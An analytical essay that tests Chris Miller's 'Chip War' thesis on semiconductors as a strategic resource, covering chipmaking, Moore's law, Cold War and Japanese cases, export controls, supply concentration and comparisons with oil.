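# Chris Miller's Chip War Thesis: Semiconductors as the Decisive Strategic Resource

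## What Miller claims, and how the chip industry works

*Chip War: The Fight for the World's Most Critical Technology* is a history of the computer chip by the economic historian Chris Miller. He argues that control over the design and manufacture of chips shapes military and economic strength and the rivalry between great powers, especially between the United States and China. Scribner published the book in October 2022, the same month the US government announced sweeping restrictions on chip exports to China, though Miller had finished writing it early that year.

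Miller is a professor of international history at the Fletcher School of Tufts University and a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. According to the *Bio* on his website, he also advises businesses and asset managers through Greenmantle, a consultancy, and advises technology start-ups, including some in semiconductors. He came to the subject as an outsider, since the three earlier books on his Fletcher School profile, *Christopher Miller*, all deal with Russia.

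Miller's question also came from studying Russia. The Soviet Union could make atomic weapons and put the first satellite and the first person into space, yet it never mastered computing. In an interview for EconoFact's *Are Semiconductors the New Oil?* (2022), Miller said that it "fell behind in economic terms and military terms because of that". He began researching why around 2015. His short answer, in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology*, was that the country could never manufacture cutting-edge chips. He had expected to write mostly about inventors, but he said at a Carnegie Council book talk (2023) that he came to take the people who made mass production possible just as seriously, because it is often easier to make a few of something than a great many. This helps explain the Soviet record, since a government can assign its best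 engineers to a handful of rockets, but chips do little for an army or an economy until factories make millions of reliable copies.

*Chip War* won the Financial Times Business Book of the Year Award for 2022, the Council on Foreign Relations' Arthur Ross Book Award and, in 2024, a history prize from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. In a 2023 review in the London Review of Books, John Lanchester recommended it as the best guide to how microchips became common in ordinary kitchens as well as weapons.

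### How a chip comes to exist

A chip ("semiconductor" and "integrated circuit" mean roughly the same thing) is a piece of silicon carrying many transistors, tiny switches that turn a circuit on or off. On stands for 1 and off for 0, and all software and stored data consist of these digits. The main processor in a 2023 iPhone had about 15 billion transistors on a surface the size of a fingernail. Phones and AI data centres both rely on advanced chips, which are made with the newest manufacturing processes. An AI chip is usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first developed for computer graphics. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, and Miller told The Ezra Klein Show in *The Most Amazing — and Dangerous — Technology in the World* (2023) that the mathematics they handle also suits training AI systems.

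The processor in an iPhone and the GPU in a data centre are produced in much the same way. Each begins at a design firm in California, Apple for the iPhone processor and Nvidia for the GPU, although Miller notes that engineers in Britain and Israel also work on the iPhone's chips. Because nobody can place billions of transistors by hand, designers use specialised software, mainly from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and Germany's Siemens. Designing one cutting-edge chip can cost $500 million before manufacturing begins.

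Neither Apple nor Nvidia owns a fab, or chip factory. Both send their leading designs to TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry, or manufacturer of chips for other firms. TSMC depends on suppliers abroad. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan sell machines that lay down and carve away thin films. ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print the circuit patterns, and Japanese companies such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo supply the light-sensitive chemicals used in that printing.

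Inside the fab, machines coat a disc of silicon with those chemicals and project a pattern of light onto it. The light changes the coating where it falls, so the next machine can etch holes only in certain places. This printing step is called lithography. Miller compares it to a microscope turned around, because the lenses shrink a large pattern instead of enlarging a small one. The fab repeats the cycle for each layer, and a finished chip has gone through thousands of steps.

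Next, packaging firms such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States enclose the bare chip in plastic or ceramic and add external connections, often at plants in Malaysia. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron make most of this memory, and TSMC itself does much of the delicate work of joining it to the processor. Once packaged, the iPhone's chip goes to China, where workers assemble the phone.

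Miller attributes this geography more to favourable tax treatment in Taiwan and South Korea, and to companies there willing to invest enormous sums in factories, than to cheap labour. Cheap labour drew the first assembly work to Hong Kong in 1963, when people still attached wires by hand. But machines account for around 70 per cent of an advanced fab's lifetime cost, Miller told the Carnegie Council, and they cost the same in Arizona as in Taiwan. American firms found that they could earn roughly the same profits from design with far less money up front.

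TSMC made the split between chip design and manufacturing workable. Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, founded it in 1987 with half the capital from Taiwan's government. He promised that it would never design its own chips, so design firms could hand over their plans without helping a competitor. Their orders gave TSMC scale, which lowered its costs, and each additional chip gave its engineers data they could use to refine the process.

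### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on the cheapest-per-transistor chip was doubling every year. He predicted that the trend would last another decade. The doubling slowed to about once every two years but went on for more than half a century, and the prediction became known as Moore's law, though no law of nature stands behind it. As a formula,

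N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T),

where N₀ is the number of transistors at the start, t the years that have passed and T the doubling time. The first commercial chips, in the early 1960s, had a handful of transistors. Going from four in 1961 to 15 billion in 2023 takes about 32 doublings in 62 years, so T comes out at just under two years. Miller puts the fall in the cost of processing or storing one piece of data at around a billionfold since 1960.

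As computing became cheaper, people found new uses for it, from missiles to corporate computers to pocket calculators and cars, and the sales kept the trend going by paying for the next round of shrinking. Each round has also been harder than the one before. Visible light has a wavelength of several hundred nanometres (billionths of a metre), far too long to draw features that are now smaller than a virus. Chipmakers moved to ultraviolet light and eventually to extreme ultraviolet, or EUV, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

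Developing a way to produce extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light took about three decades. Inside an EUV machine, a droplet of tin thirty millionths of a metre wide flies through a vacuum at some 200 miles an hour. A laser strikes it once to warm it and again to turn it into plasma at around half a million degrees, and the machine repeats this 50,000 times a second. The American firm Cymer worked out the method. Trumpf in Germany builds the laser, which has 457,329 parts, and Zeiss, also German, makes the mirrors. ASML assembles the machines and is the only company that sells them. Each one cost about $150 million when Miller wrote.

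An advanced fab full of such equipment cost around $20 billion in 2023. Miller compares it with an aircraft carrier, which costs half as much and serves for fifty years, while a fab stays at the cutting edge for perhaps two. By his count, only three companies were then near the cutting edge: TSMC, Samsung and Intel, with Intel a generation or two behind. The process that made transistors almost free also made factories so expensive that most manufacturers could no longer compete. It also makes catching up harder, because by the time a country can match today's best chip, the leaders will be making better ones.

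### The thesis as an argument

Miller is a narrative historian, and his thesis is easier to test as a set of premises with a conclusion:

1. Computing power, the amount of calculation that available chips can perform, is a main source of military and economic power.
2. Making advanced chips depends on a few choke points, steps that so few firms or countries control that they can cut others off.
3. Whoever holds the choke points can deny computing power to rivals.

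Therefore, control of chips shapes competition between great powers.

The abstract for Miller's MIT talk, *Chip War*, opens with the claim that "military, economic, and geopolitical power are built on a foundation of computer chips". Armed forces rely on chips to sense what is happening, communicate it, interpret it and guide munitions to a target. Miller told The Ezra Klein Show that finding a target before it moves is harder than guiding a HIMARS rocket (an American precision weapon that Ukraine has used against Russia) to it, and takes a great deal of computing. He told EconoFact that access to the best chips will be "crucial to the future of military power".

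Miller also offers economic evidence. A new car may contain a thousand chips, and the shortage of 2020 and 2021 cost carmakers an estimated $200 billion in sales. World chip production rose in both years, but demand rose faster. The shortage shows how badly an economy suffers without chips, though it does not by itself establish that a country with more or better chips than its neighbours grows more powerful, which Miller's premise requires.

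In a passage from the book that Klein read back to him, Miller writes that the production of computing power "depends fundamentally on a series of choke points", among them tools, chemicals and software that sometimes only one company makes. He prefers to call the industry international rather than global, because a small number of countries control access to it. *Chips and Chokepoints* (Regan, 2026) reports a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University in which Miller said that no country can produce even "a moderately advanced chip on its own". However, he told EconoFact that much of the supply chain has suppliers in several places, and that the extraordinary concentration is in fabrication. At Carnegie Mellon he said that dependence on a supplier matters little where other sources exist or where producers can quickly expand output, but that chips mostly meet neither condition.

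Miller uses a phrase from political science, "weaponized interdependence," for the power to deny access. It describes states that use a privileged position in a shared network to exclude or punish competitors. Because the United States and its allies hold key positions in the chip industry's network, he told Klein, Washington "is able to say China can't have access" to certain tools, software and AI chips, and can make firms in other countries comply. He still held this view in November 2026. In *المعركة التالية هي حرب الرقائق* (2026), an Arabic translation of his column for the Financial Times, he judged America's choke points to be strong because Chinese chipmakers rely on foreign toolmakers, above all ASML. He applies the same premise to China. In the English text, published in The Straits Times as *The chip war's next battleground* (2026), he describes both governments as probing for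 weaknesses, including in rare earth minerals.

### A weak reading and a strong one

The conclusion that control of chips "shapes" competition can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that chips are one major source of power among others, and the three premises are enough to support it. The strong reading is that chips decide the contest. This also requires that computing power outweigh a rival's advantages in everything else, and that the denial of chips be thorough enough, and last long enough, to matter.

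Some of Miller's sentences lean towards the strong reading. Squatrito, in a journal review, quotes the book's hedged statement that the rivalry between the United States and China "may well be determined by computing ...". Lanchester quotes another, on the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War: "the Cold War was over; Silicon Valley had won". But the boldest versions tend to come from other people. On its page for *Chip War*, Simon & Schuster attributes America's Cold War victory to the country's ability to harness computing power, and quotes the New York Times review, in which the chip industry "determines" the balance of geopolitical power. Klein, introducing Miller as his guest, said that whoever controls semiconductors controls the future.

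The best evidence for the weak reading is more recent. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025, Miller (2025) named three key inputs to leadership in AI: computing power, brain power and electrical power. He gave the United States a commanding lead in chips and a shrinking edge in talent, and China a large advantage in electricity. Among the risks to America's position, he listed the possibility that software innovation could make computing power less important. This suggests he does not think chips alone decide who leads in AI.

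His remarks on Taiwan support the same conclusion, but less strongly. He told Klein that it is "probably an oversimplification" to call chips a primary reason for American or Chinese interest in the island, because both countries were involved there before chips existed. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that peace in the Taiwan Strait is "about far more than securing our chip supply". Both remarks are about why governments care about Taiwan, and a resource could decide a war without having been the motive for it.

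Miller has not moved steadily from the bold claim to the cautious one. At Carnegie Mellon in February 2026, two months after the Senate hearing, he complained that ChatGPT had explained how AI works without mentioning computing power, which in Regan's account he considers the primary driver of AI's growth. The two positions are compatible if computing power drives the technology while national leadership also depends on who can power the data centres, train the engineers and put AI to use across the economy. In his Senate testimony, Miller doubted that AI is nearing a threshold after which it would leap ahead, and expected it to change economies through many applications over many years. This matters for the strong reading because a lead of a year or two in chips might settle everything if there were such a threshold, whereas gradual adoption over decades gives a rival time to use its other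 strengths.

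## Has computing power decided rivalries between great powers?

Principus' *Chris Miller* reproduces a passage of *Chip War* in which Miller writes that "the fate of nations has turned on their ability to harness computing power". This is the strongest form of his first premise, and he supports it with history. Among his cases, only the Cold War is a finished rivalry between great powers. Japan, Taiwan and China show how leading or lagging in chips affected countries in other positions. Making chips is also different from using them, since a country can sell more chips than any other and still use computers poorly, or buy computing power it cannot produce.

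### Missiles, the Moon and the Soviet copy

The US government was the first large customer for chips. The computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon used chips from Fairchild in California, and the one in the Minuteman II nuclear missile used chips from Texas Instruments. Both computers had to be small and light, so the government paid prices that makers of ordinary electronics would have refused. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2024), reviewing *Chip War* for the Economic History Association's journal, accepts Miller's account of this early demand but complains that Miller largely skips the later defence programmes that subsidised research and bought the results. The causation in this episode also runs opposite to Miller's premise, because rivalry with Moscow led the government to buy chips before they had much effect on that rivalry.

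The Soviet Union began only a few years behind the United States in chipmaking. In the 1960s, American engineers who had defected persuaded its leaders to build Zelenograd, a closed city devoted to microelectronics. The KGB, the Soviet security service, set up Directorate T in 1963 to acquire Western technology. Soviet policy was to copy American chips, which Miller blames on one powerful official in Moscow.

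Miller argues that, under Moore's law, copying guaranteed that the Soviet Union would stay behind. If transistor counts double every two years, a country that lags by L years makes chips with 1/2^(L/2) as many transistors as the leader's. That is a quarter as many after a four-year lag and one thirty-second after a ten-year lag. In his 2023 review for Joint Force Quarterly, US Air Force major Brennan Gallagher adds that Soviet spies could obtain the most advanced chips but not the precise processes for making them.

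Flamm doubts that one official's bad judgement explains much. Private chipmakers that let a leading firm pay for research and then tried to copy the results usually did badly too. He faults Miller for leaving out the economic reason, the learning curve, by which the cost of each chip falls as a manufacturer's total past output grows.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm's chips cost $10 each once it has made a million of them, and that every further doubling of its total output cuts the cost by 20 per cent. After d doublings,

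cost per chip = $10 × 0.8^d.

A leader that has made 16 million chips has doubled its total output four times since its first million and pays about $4.10 per chip. If it sells them for $5, it earns 90 cents on each, while a copier that has made only a million loses $5. The copier can also reach $4.10 by making 16 million chips, but by then the leader may have made 32 million and be paying $3.28. Stealing the design does not close this gap, because the copier still lacks production experience.

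A Soviet factory did not have to make a profit, so losses alone would not have closed it. But it needed to produce in volume, and Miller points out that the West had a far larger civilian market for electronics. That market mattered so much because of the learning curve.

The lag's effect on Soviet forces is less certain. Flamm notes that the CIA's analysts mostly compared chips on commercial sale, and warned that they could not easily see laboratory models or the small batches made for weapons. The National Security Agency, America's eavesdropping service, had a higher opinion of Soviet work. In the mid-1980s it found keystroke recorders inside electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. Some dated from the mid-1970s, and their circuits impressed the agency's engineers. In declassified reports, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union imported enough equipment and materials to meet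 its military needs, though at very high cost, and that civilian industry suffered most. On this evidence, poor chips harmed the Soviet economy more than its most important weapons. Economic harm could still reduce a country's power, but more slowly, and the harm from poor chips is hard to separate from that caused by the other failings of central planning.

### The offset strategy and the Gulf War

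Miller's military case rests on the offset strategy, an American plan from the 1970s. Planners believed that the Soviet Union had more weapons, and they set out to compensate with better ones, using chips to sense targets and guide munitions. Miller sees the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that the strategy worked, since American guided weapons helped to rout an Iraqi army whose equipment was largely Soviet.

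The dates don't fit well with Miller's line that Silicon Valley had won the Cold War. Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell in 1989, more than a year before the first American bomb hit Baghdad, so the Gulf War could reveal an American advantage but not end the Cold War. Better evidence for his claim is that Soviet commanders had already noticed that advantage. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, warned in 1984 that new conventional weapons were approaching nuclear ones in their effect. But the United States never tested the offset strategy in battle against the Soviet army, and Iraq was a much weaker opponent. The newsletter *The Chip Letter*, in a mostly admiring review of the book, says the Soviet Union's wider economic failings probably mattered more than the chips in American weapons.

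In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno raise a problem for the strong reading of Miller's thesis. Soviet technology trailed America's from the 1970s onwards, yet the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival. Its nuclear weapons and very large army made it powerful even without the best chips. If computing power decided the contest, it did so slowly, and other factors contributed a good deal.

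### Japan, Taiwan and China

While the Soviet Union struggled to copy American chips, Japanese companies overtook American companies in memory chips during the 1980s. This worried American officials because their plan for offsetting the Soviet Union's larger forces depended on electronics. In 1989 the Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara argued that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. Miller sees the episode as a challenge to American power from an ally.

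The US government restricted trade in chips, pressed Japan to open its market and helped fund SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip companies. Flamm's sharpest criticism is of Miller's account of the American recovery that followed in the 1990s. Miller credits the recovery to Micron, which had begun making memory chips in the late 1970s. Flamm finds this implausible because most of the growth in American sales came from other products, such as the processors in personal computers. He also objects that Miller's account of SEMATECH stops in 1990, only three years after it began, though the consortium lasted more than twenty. SEMATECH later helped coordinate research across the industry, which shortened the gap between generations of manufacturing equipment from three years to two. Chip prices then fell faster than ever before, and America's market share overtook Japan's.

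Miller has since given an explanation closer to Flamm's. In January 2025 he said on episode 3 of *Tech Unheard*, a podcast from the British chip designer Arm, that Japan's conglomerates had pursued market share over profit. When their banks stopped lending so freely, they were not profitable enough to raise money from investors. The conglomerates also did most things in-house and paid less attention to changes outside, so Intel profited from the personal computer years before they did.

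Japan is a difficult case for any claim that leading the chip industry makes a country a great power. It led in memory chips and still depended on the United States for its defence. Miller can reply that his premise is about computing power, and that the United States kept more of it by designing processors and putting computers in offices. The reply is fair, but it implies that using chips matters at least as much as making them.

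Chipmaking has given Taiwan leverage over the countries that depend on it, but has not made Taiwan a great power or a match for China. According to Gallagher, Morris Chang left the United States after Texas Instruments passed him over for chief executive, and the company he founded, TSMC, gave Washington a reason to protect the island. Miller writes that Taiwan's leaders regard the chip industry as their greatest source of international leverage.

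Flamm thinks Miller makes the rise of TSMC look too much like the work of one visionary with a helpful government. Chang's model relied on design software that the US government had supported in the 1970s and early 1980s, and Miller does not ask why nobody built a company like TSMC in America first. Taiwan also tried to create a memory-chip industry in the 1990s. In the early 2000s its memory sales roughly equalled its foundry sales, but the effort later failed. Miller leaves this out, and describing only the policy that succeeded can make a government look wiser than it was.

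Flamm also wants a fuller explanation of why so few companies remain. Seventeen American firms were making chips in 1965, when a leading production line cost about $1 million. By 2001 a leading fab cost $2 billion, and around three dozen firms worldwide could still make the newest chips. Flamm's charge that growing concentration "goes unnoticed" is too harsh, since Miller himself notes that only three companies are left. But Miller says less about how rising costs drove out the others, which a government trying to catch up needs to know.

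China had been trying to catch up for decades before 2022. Miller describes a policy during the Cultural Revolution based on the idea that every worker could produce transistors, and calls it an abject failure. Flamm believes Miller has taken a slogan literally. Other histories describe dozens of regional chip factories in a chaotic, decentralised system, but not workers across the electronics industry making their own transistors. After 2000 the state spent heavily and in a more centralised way, but Flamm finds Miller vague about the policies of this period.

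Miller infers that China remained vulnerable because its companies still needed foreign chips and the foreign tools to make them. China's record supports this inference but also shows a limit to his premise. The country became the world's second-largest economy while buying most of its advanced chips abroad. It could do this without leading in chipmaking as long as other countries would sell it the computing power it needed.

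### Did export controls hold the Soviet Union back?

For most of the Cold War, the West would not sell its best technology to Moscow. CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in 1949 with the United States, most of its NATO allies and eventually Japan as members. They met in Paris to agree on lists of goods with both civilian and military uses to withhold from the Soviet bloc.

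Flamm finds Miller inconsistent about such controls. Miller thinks people overstate how much the controls slowed the Soviet Union, but when he turns to China, he writes that restrictions "could also be a devastatingly powerful weapon". Flamm says the reader "is left wondering what changed".

Miller has good evidence on the Soviet Union. Lind and Mastanduno report that about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology by the early 1980s, about sixty of them from the consulate near Silicon Valley. American and West German companies helped build the most advanced Soviet chip plant. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut America's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, but the Soviet Union never caught up.

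Some evidence points the other way. In 1978 Maurice Mountain estimated that the Defense Department's export controls had contributed to a lead of two to five years in electronics, though he was judging a programme he had directed. Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology imports Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military power.

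Lind and Mastanduno put more weight on the Soviet economy's inability to use what it obtained. Managers were rewarded for meeting quotas, and a new process could interrupt production. In one of Hanson's examples, the managers of a chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve as "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". Factories that needed such detailed instructions were unlikely to improve on a stolen chip process.

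The lengthening of the supply chain may reconcile Miller's two judgements. In the 1950s and 1960s, he told Arm, companies such as Texas Instruments made their own wafers, chemicals and test equipment. Flamm observes that as specialist firms took over these jobs, anyone copying the technology had to import more and more things. China now faces many more choke points than the Soviet Union did in 1965, including machines that only one company sells. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that stealing the blueprints of such a machine is not enough, because technicians learn much of the work from one another. Soviet engineers had the same problem, but with fewer kinds of machine.

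Another explanation is the Soviet Union's own weakness. If its economy would have fallen behind anyway, controls could have done little more to hold it back. They could make a larger difference to a country that would otherwise catch up. On this view, Miller can consistently think that CoCom mattered little and that controls on China might matter a great deal.

China's strength gives export controls more to prevent, but it also helps China get round them. Lind and Mastanduno argue that Chinese firms are far better than Soviet ones at absorbing foreign technology. They give the example of solar panels, where China used Australian expertise and Californian capital to come to dominate the world market. They add that CoCom's members did at most a tenth of their trade with the Soviet bloc, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Allies therefore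 have more to lose by cooperating. The longer supply chain removes the contradiction in Miller's argument, but it does not show that the controls will be devastating. Miller himself was more modest in 2024, saying that even the most effective controls can only "throw sand in the gears".

### Making a technology or spreading it

The Soviet difficulty in absorbing technology also fits a rival theory of how technology makes countries powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues against the idea that a country rises by dominating the newest industries. The IMF's review of the book (2024) calls this idea the leading-sectors theory and credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularising it. Ding argues that a general-purpose technology such as electricity contributes most to growth decades after its invention, once many industries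 have reorganised their work around it. In his view, the advantage goes to the country that spreads the technology most widely, which depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant laboratories.

Japan is one of Ding's main cases. In the 1980s, many people expected it to overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and chips. In his account, America stayed ahead because it spread computers through more of its economy and trained more people to work with them. This outcome is hard to explain with the leading-sectors theory or with any version of Miller's thesis that measures power by chip production.

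Miller has moved some way towards Ding's view. The show notes for *The Semiconductor Century with Chris Miller*, a May 2025 episode of the podcast The Generalist, list among its topics why adoption is a better marker of a technology's impact than its capabilities, though the wording is the host's. In his Senate testimony that December, Miller said that leadership in AI would depend partly on "broad application of AI in every economic sector". He wanted high schools, vocational programmes and community colleges to teach people to use AI in whatever field they worked, a recommendation consistent with Ding's argument. But he also called keeping the United States' lead in computing power a critical national interest.

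He may have become less certain since then. Signal Hub's *Semiconductors & Advanced Manufacturing* (2026), a digest that paraphrases him, describes him as undecided about whether power comes from making goods or from earning the profits from them. Its example is Ukraine, which used impressive software to coordinate drones full of Chinese components.

Ding's theory has its own gap on chips. A country can spread a technology only if it can obtain it, and in the cases that best support Ding, nobody was withholding the technology. American offices in the 1980s could fill their computers with Japanese memory chips because Japan was willing to sell them. If a supplier can refuse to sell, and the buyer cannot find or build a substitute in time, the country that makes the chips can also limit how widely its rival uses them.

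## Are chips the new oil?

Miller's second premise is that advanced chips have very few suppliers, which would make a lost one harder to replace. The slogan attached to this premise, that chips are the new oil, comes mostly from other people. Simon & Schuster calls microchips "the new oil" in its description of the book. The economist Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was more careful in an endorsement that EconoFact's host read aloud: "Semiconductors may be to the 21st century, what oil was to the 20th." ITIF, a Washington think tank, titled a podcast episode *Microchips Are the New Oil, With Chris Miller*. When the host told Miller that this was the premise of his book, he talked about how much people depend on chips and how hard they are to make, and did not repeat the phrase.

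Jerry Sanders, who ran the American chipmaker AMD, was already comparing chips to oil in the 1980s, decades before Miller's book. According to E-International Relations' *Review*, Miller asks his readers whether Sanders was wrong. A history of AMD, *A Case Study In Realizing The American Dream*, has a section titled "The Crude Oil of the '80s" in its chapter on Japan. Sanders faced Japanese competition, so he had an obvious interest in persuading Washington that chips were as vital as oil.

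Miller mentions oil mainly to show how chips differ from it. In the book's introduction, which an investment newsletter reprinted as *The Revolution's Frail Foundation* (2024), he argues that no other part of the economy depends on so few firms. In a passage included in Energy Skeptic's *Book review of "Chip War" and the Fragility of microchips*, he answers the rival slogan that data is the new oil by writing that "there's a finite number of semiconductors that can store and process data". In an interview with the investment firm William Blair, he called chips "even more politically influential than oil".

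### How concentrated is chip production?

Four of these five figures come from the book's introduction. Miller gave the other, for advanced processors, to EconoFact in October 2022.

| Supplier | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 37% | Computing power that the world adds in a year, from all kinds of chips |
| Taiwan | 90% | Output of the most advanced processors only |
| Two South Korean companies | 44% | Output of memory chips |
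| ASML | 100% | Output of EUV lithography machines |
| OPEC, a group of oil-exporting governments | 40% | Output of oil |

Miller makes an uneven comparison when he writes that OPEC's share "looks unimpressive". OPEC's 40 per cent is a share of all oil, while the two highest figures for chips cover one class of processor and one type of machine, and a narrower category usually gives a higher share. He did the same when he told William Blair that Saudi Arabia produces 10 to 15 per cent of the world's oil and Taiwan 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. The closest match to Saudi Arabia's share is Taiwan's 37 per cent, which is still about three times as large, though slightly below OPEC's share.

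OPEC and Taiwan also pose different risks. OPEC's members meet to manage supply, so their share indicates how much pressure they could deliberately apply if they agreed. TSMC tries to sell as many chips as it can, and Taiwan's share mainly measures what the world could lose to a war, a blockade or an earthquake.

Newer figures mostly measure sales, so they cannot directly update the 37 per cent. The research firm TrendForce estimated TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 72.5 per cent in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), up from the 64.4 per cent that Focus Taiwan reported for 2024. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives 75 per cent for the third quarter and attributes part of the rise in the industry's revenue to higher prices. Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) forecasts only 44 per cent for the year, but Zeng's employer,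 IDC, defines the market more widely, to include companies that manufacture their own designs.

TSMC also faces more competition at the cutting edge than it did in 2022. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips, made with the newest generation of processes, to market before TSMC did. However, reaching the market first does not mean producing in volume, and by Counterpoint's count Samsung's share of foundry revenue fell to 6.4 per cent in the third quarter.

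South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix have a large lead in memory chips but face a new competitor, China's CXMT. Park (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, reports Counterpoint's revenue shares for DRAM, the type of memory that computers use while they are working. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 38 per cent and SK Hynix 29 per cent, while CXMT had 9 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Overall, Miller's claim about concentration has held up well, and best for EUV machines, where ASML still has no competitor.

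### Five ways to compare chips with oil

Concentration is the first point of comparison, and here chips look more vulnerable than oil, though by less than the book's figures suggest.

Chips are also much less interchangeable than oil. Crude oil comes in different grades, but a refinery that loses one supplier can usually buy from another. A smartphone needs more than a dozen chips, and an audio chip cannot replace a missing radio chip. In the summer of 2022, the chip shortage left General Motors with almost 100,000 vehicles in storage waiting for parts. A company with a tiny share of world output can therefore stop a factory if it is the only source of one component.

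This makes older chips more important than Miller's figures imply. Asia Times complained in its review that the book barely mentions large parts of the industry. In *The Endless Chip War* (2026), an interview with the engineer Rakesh Kumar, War on the Rocks said that roughly two-thirds of chips use technology from before 2005. Kumar said that replacing them with advanced chips would mean redesigning products and, for cars, aircraft and medical devices, recertifying them. Some weapons may have to keep the older chips because they withstand harsh conditions better.

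A third difference is that the location of oil depends on geology, while that of chip production depends on accumulated know-how. Miller told William Blair that governments can subsidise a fab, but people learn the most valuable skills only by working for years at a leading company. Toolmakers and chipmakers also develop their products together, planning five or ten years ahead, which makes it hard for a newcomer to join. Miller was confident that the biggest chipmakers five years later would all be established firms. But CXMT's growth suggests that a determined government can help a newcomer catch up faster, at least in memory chips.

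Unlike an oil deposit, chipmaking know-how can be moved, and TSMC has been building fabs in Arizona and Japan. Know-how is also harder to seize. An army that captures an oilfield can bring in its own engineers and pump the oil, but one that captured TSMC's fabs would need the cooperation of their staff, a steady supply of foreign parts and chemicals, and working machines. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, describes a reported switch that lets ASML disable its EUV machines remotely.

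Coal, gas and batteries can each replace oil for some uses, while no other device can do what chips do at close to the same cost. But a buyer may not need the best chip. It can link more of the older ones, which uses more electricity, or write software that needs fewer calculations. Better design also helps, since GPUs suit AI without necessarily having more transistors than ordinary processors. New materials could eventually replace silicon, but they might create new dependencies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Next Chip Race* warns of China's growing influence over the alternatives.

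The fifth difference matters most for an embargo. An engine burns oil once, while a chip can go on calculating for years. Suppose that the world has 100 units of computing power and one country owns 20 of them. Its rivals then stop selling it chips, it cannot make any itself, and the world total doubles:

share before = 20 / 100 = 20%

share after = 20 / 200 = 10%

The country can still do every calculation it could before, and its share has halved only because everyone else has added computing power. Another doubling would take it to 5 per cent. Chips also wear out, which adds to the loss. If a tenth of the country's computing power failed each year and the world total took three years to double, it would end with 20 × 0.9³, or about 14.6 units, and a share of 7.3 per cent.

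Now suppose that a country burns a million barrels of oil a day, produces none and has 90 million in storage. A complete embargo leaves it unharmed for 90 days and then stops its cars, lorries and aircraft. The country is suddenly much worse off than before, whereas the chip embargo works slowly and mostly makes a country fall behind others.

The harm a chip embargo does therefore depends on what the embargoed country wants to do. Guiding a missile takes a fixed amount of computing power, so a country that has enough can still do it when its rivals acquire more. Training an AI model to match the world's best takes more computing power each year, so a country with a fixed stock of chips soon falls behind, and it falls behind sooner if the rest of the world adds computing power faster.

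The example fits data centres better than factories. A carmaker needs new chips for every car, and a missile destroys its chips when it explodes. Manufacturers use up chips, so losing the supply can stop production as quickly as losing fuel.

### Are chips the scarcest resource?

Kumar makes a broader claim for chips than Miller does. The American edition of his 2026 book is titled *Chip Age: How Semiconductors Became the World's Most Powerful Resource*. The British edition, from Icon Books, has a milder subtitle about how chips shaped the past and will define the future. His evidence includes war games about TSMC's fabs and American contingency plans to evacuate the company's engineers if China invades. He also says that the Soviet Union lost the Cold War because it was denied chip technology, which is a stronger claim than the evidence on Soviet weapons and the planned economy supports.

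War games show that governments consider chips vital, but they don't show that chips matter more than energy or food. Kumar is more restrained about the present. He told War on the Rocks that countries have fought over chips since their invention, and that today's stakes are different but "not necessarily higher".

Critics of singling out chips can point to other limits on computing power. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips but only enough electricity for 60,000 gains nothing from buying more chips until it finds more power. Better algorithms can have the same effect as extra hardware, since a program that needs half as many calculations doubles what the existing chips can do. Both chips and algorithms also depend on talented people. Miller accepts much of this, as he showed in his Senate testimony on chips, talent and electricity.

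The best reply is that chips are easier to withhold than most other inputs to AI. The United States can stop companies from selling China certain machines and chips, but it has no such control over China's electricity or mathematical talent. This makes chips a useful means of pressure even if electricity or talent limits a country's AI industry more. Any other input with few suppliers can serve the same purpose.

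Rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and many other components, are the clearest case. China refines most of the world's supply. *The New Cold War of Rocks vs. Chips* (Feffer, 2026) describes the result as a contest between two powers with different strengths. The choke points in rare earths and chips are linked, because chipmaking tools contain rare earths.

Miller's November 2026 column in The Straits Times is about that entanglement. He writes that AI supply chains "now look set to become the prime battleground" between the two countries. In October 2025, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Busan, South Korea, to ease tariffs and controls on rare earths and chipmaking tools. Miller argues that both governments treated the truce as a chance to prepare. China hoped to reduce its dependence on foreign chips, and the United States needed time to find rare earths elsewhere. The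 truce was due to expire in January 2027, and a summit in Shenzhen in November ended without an extension.

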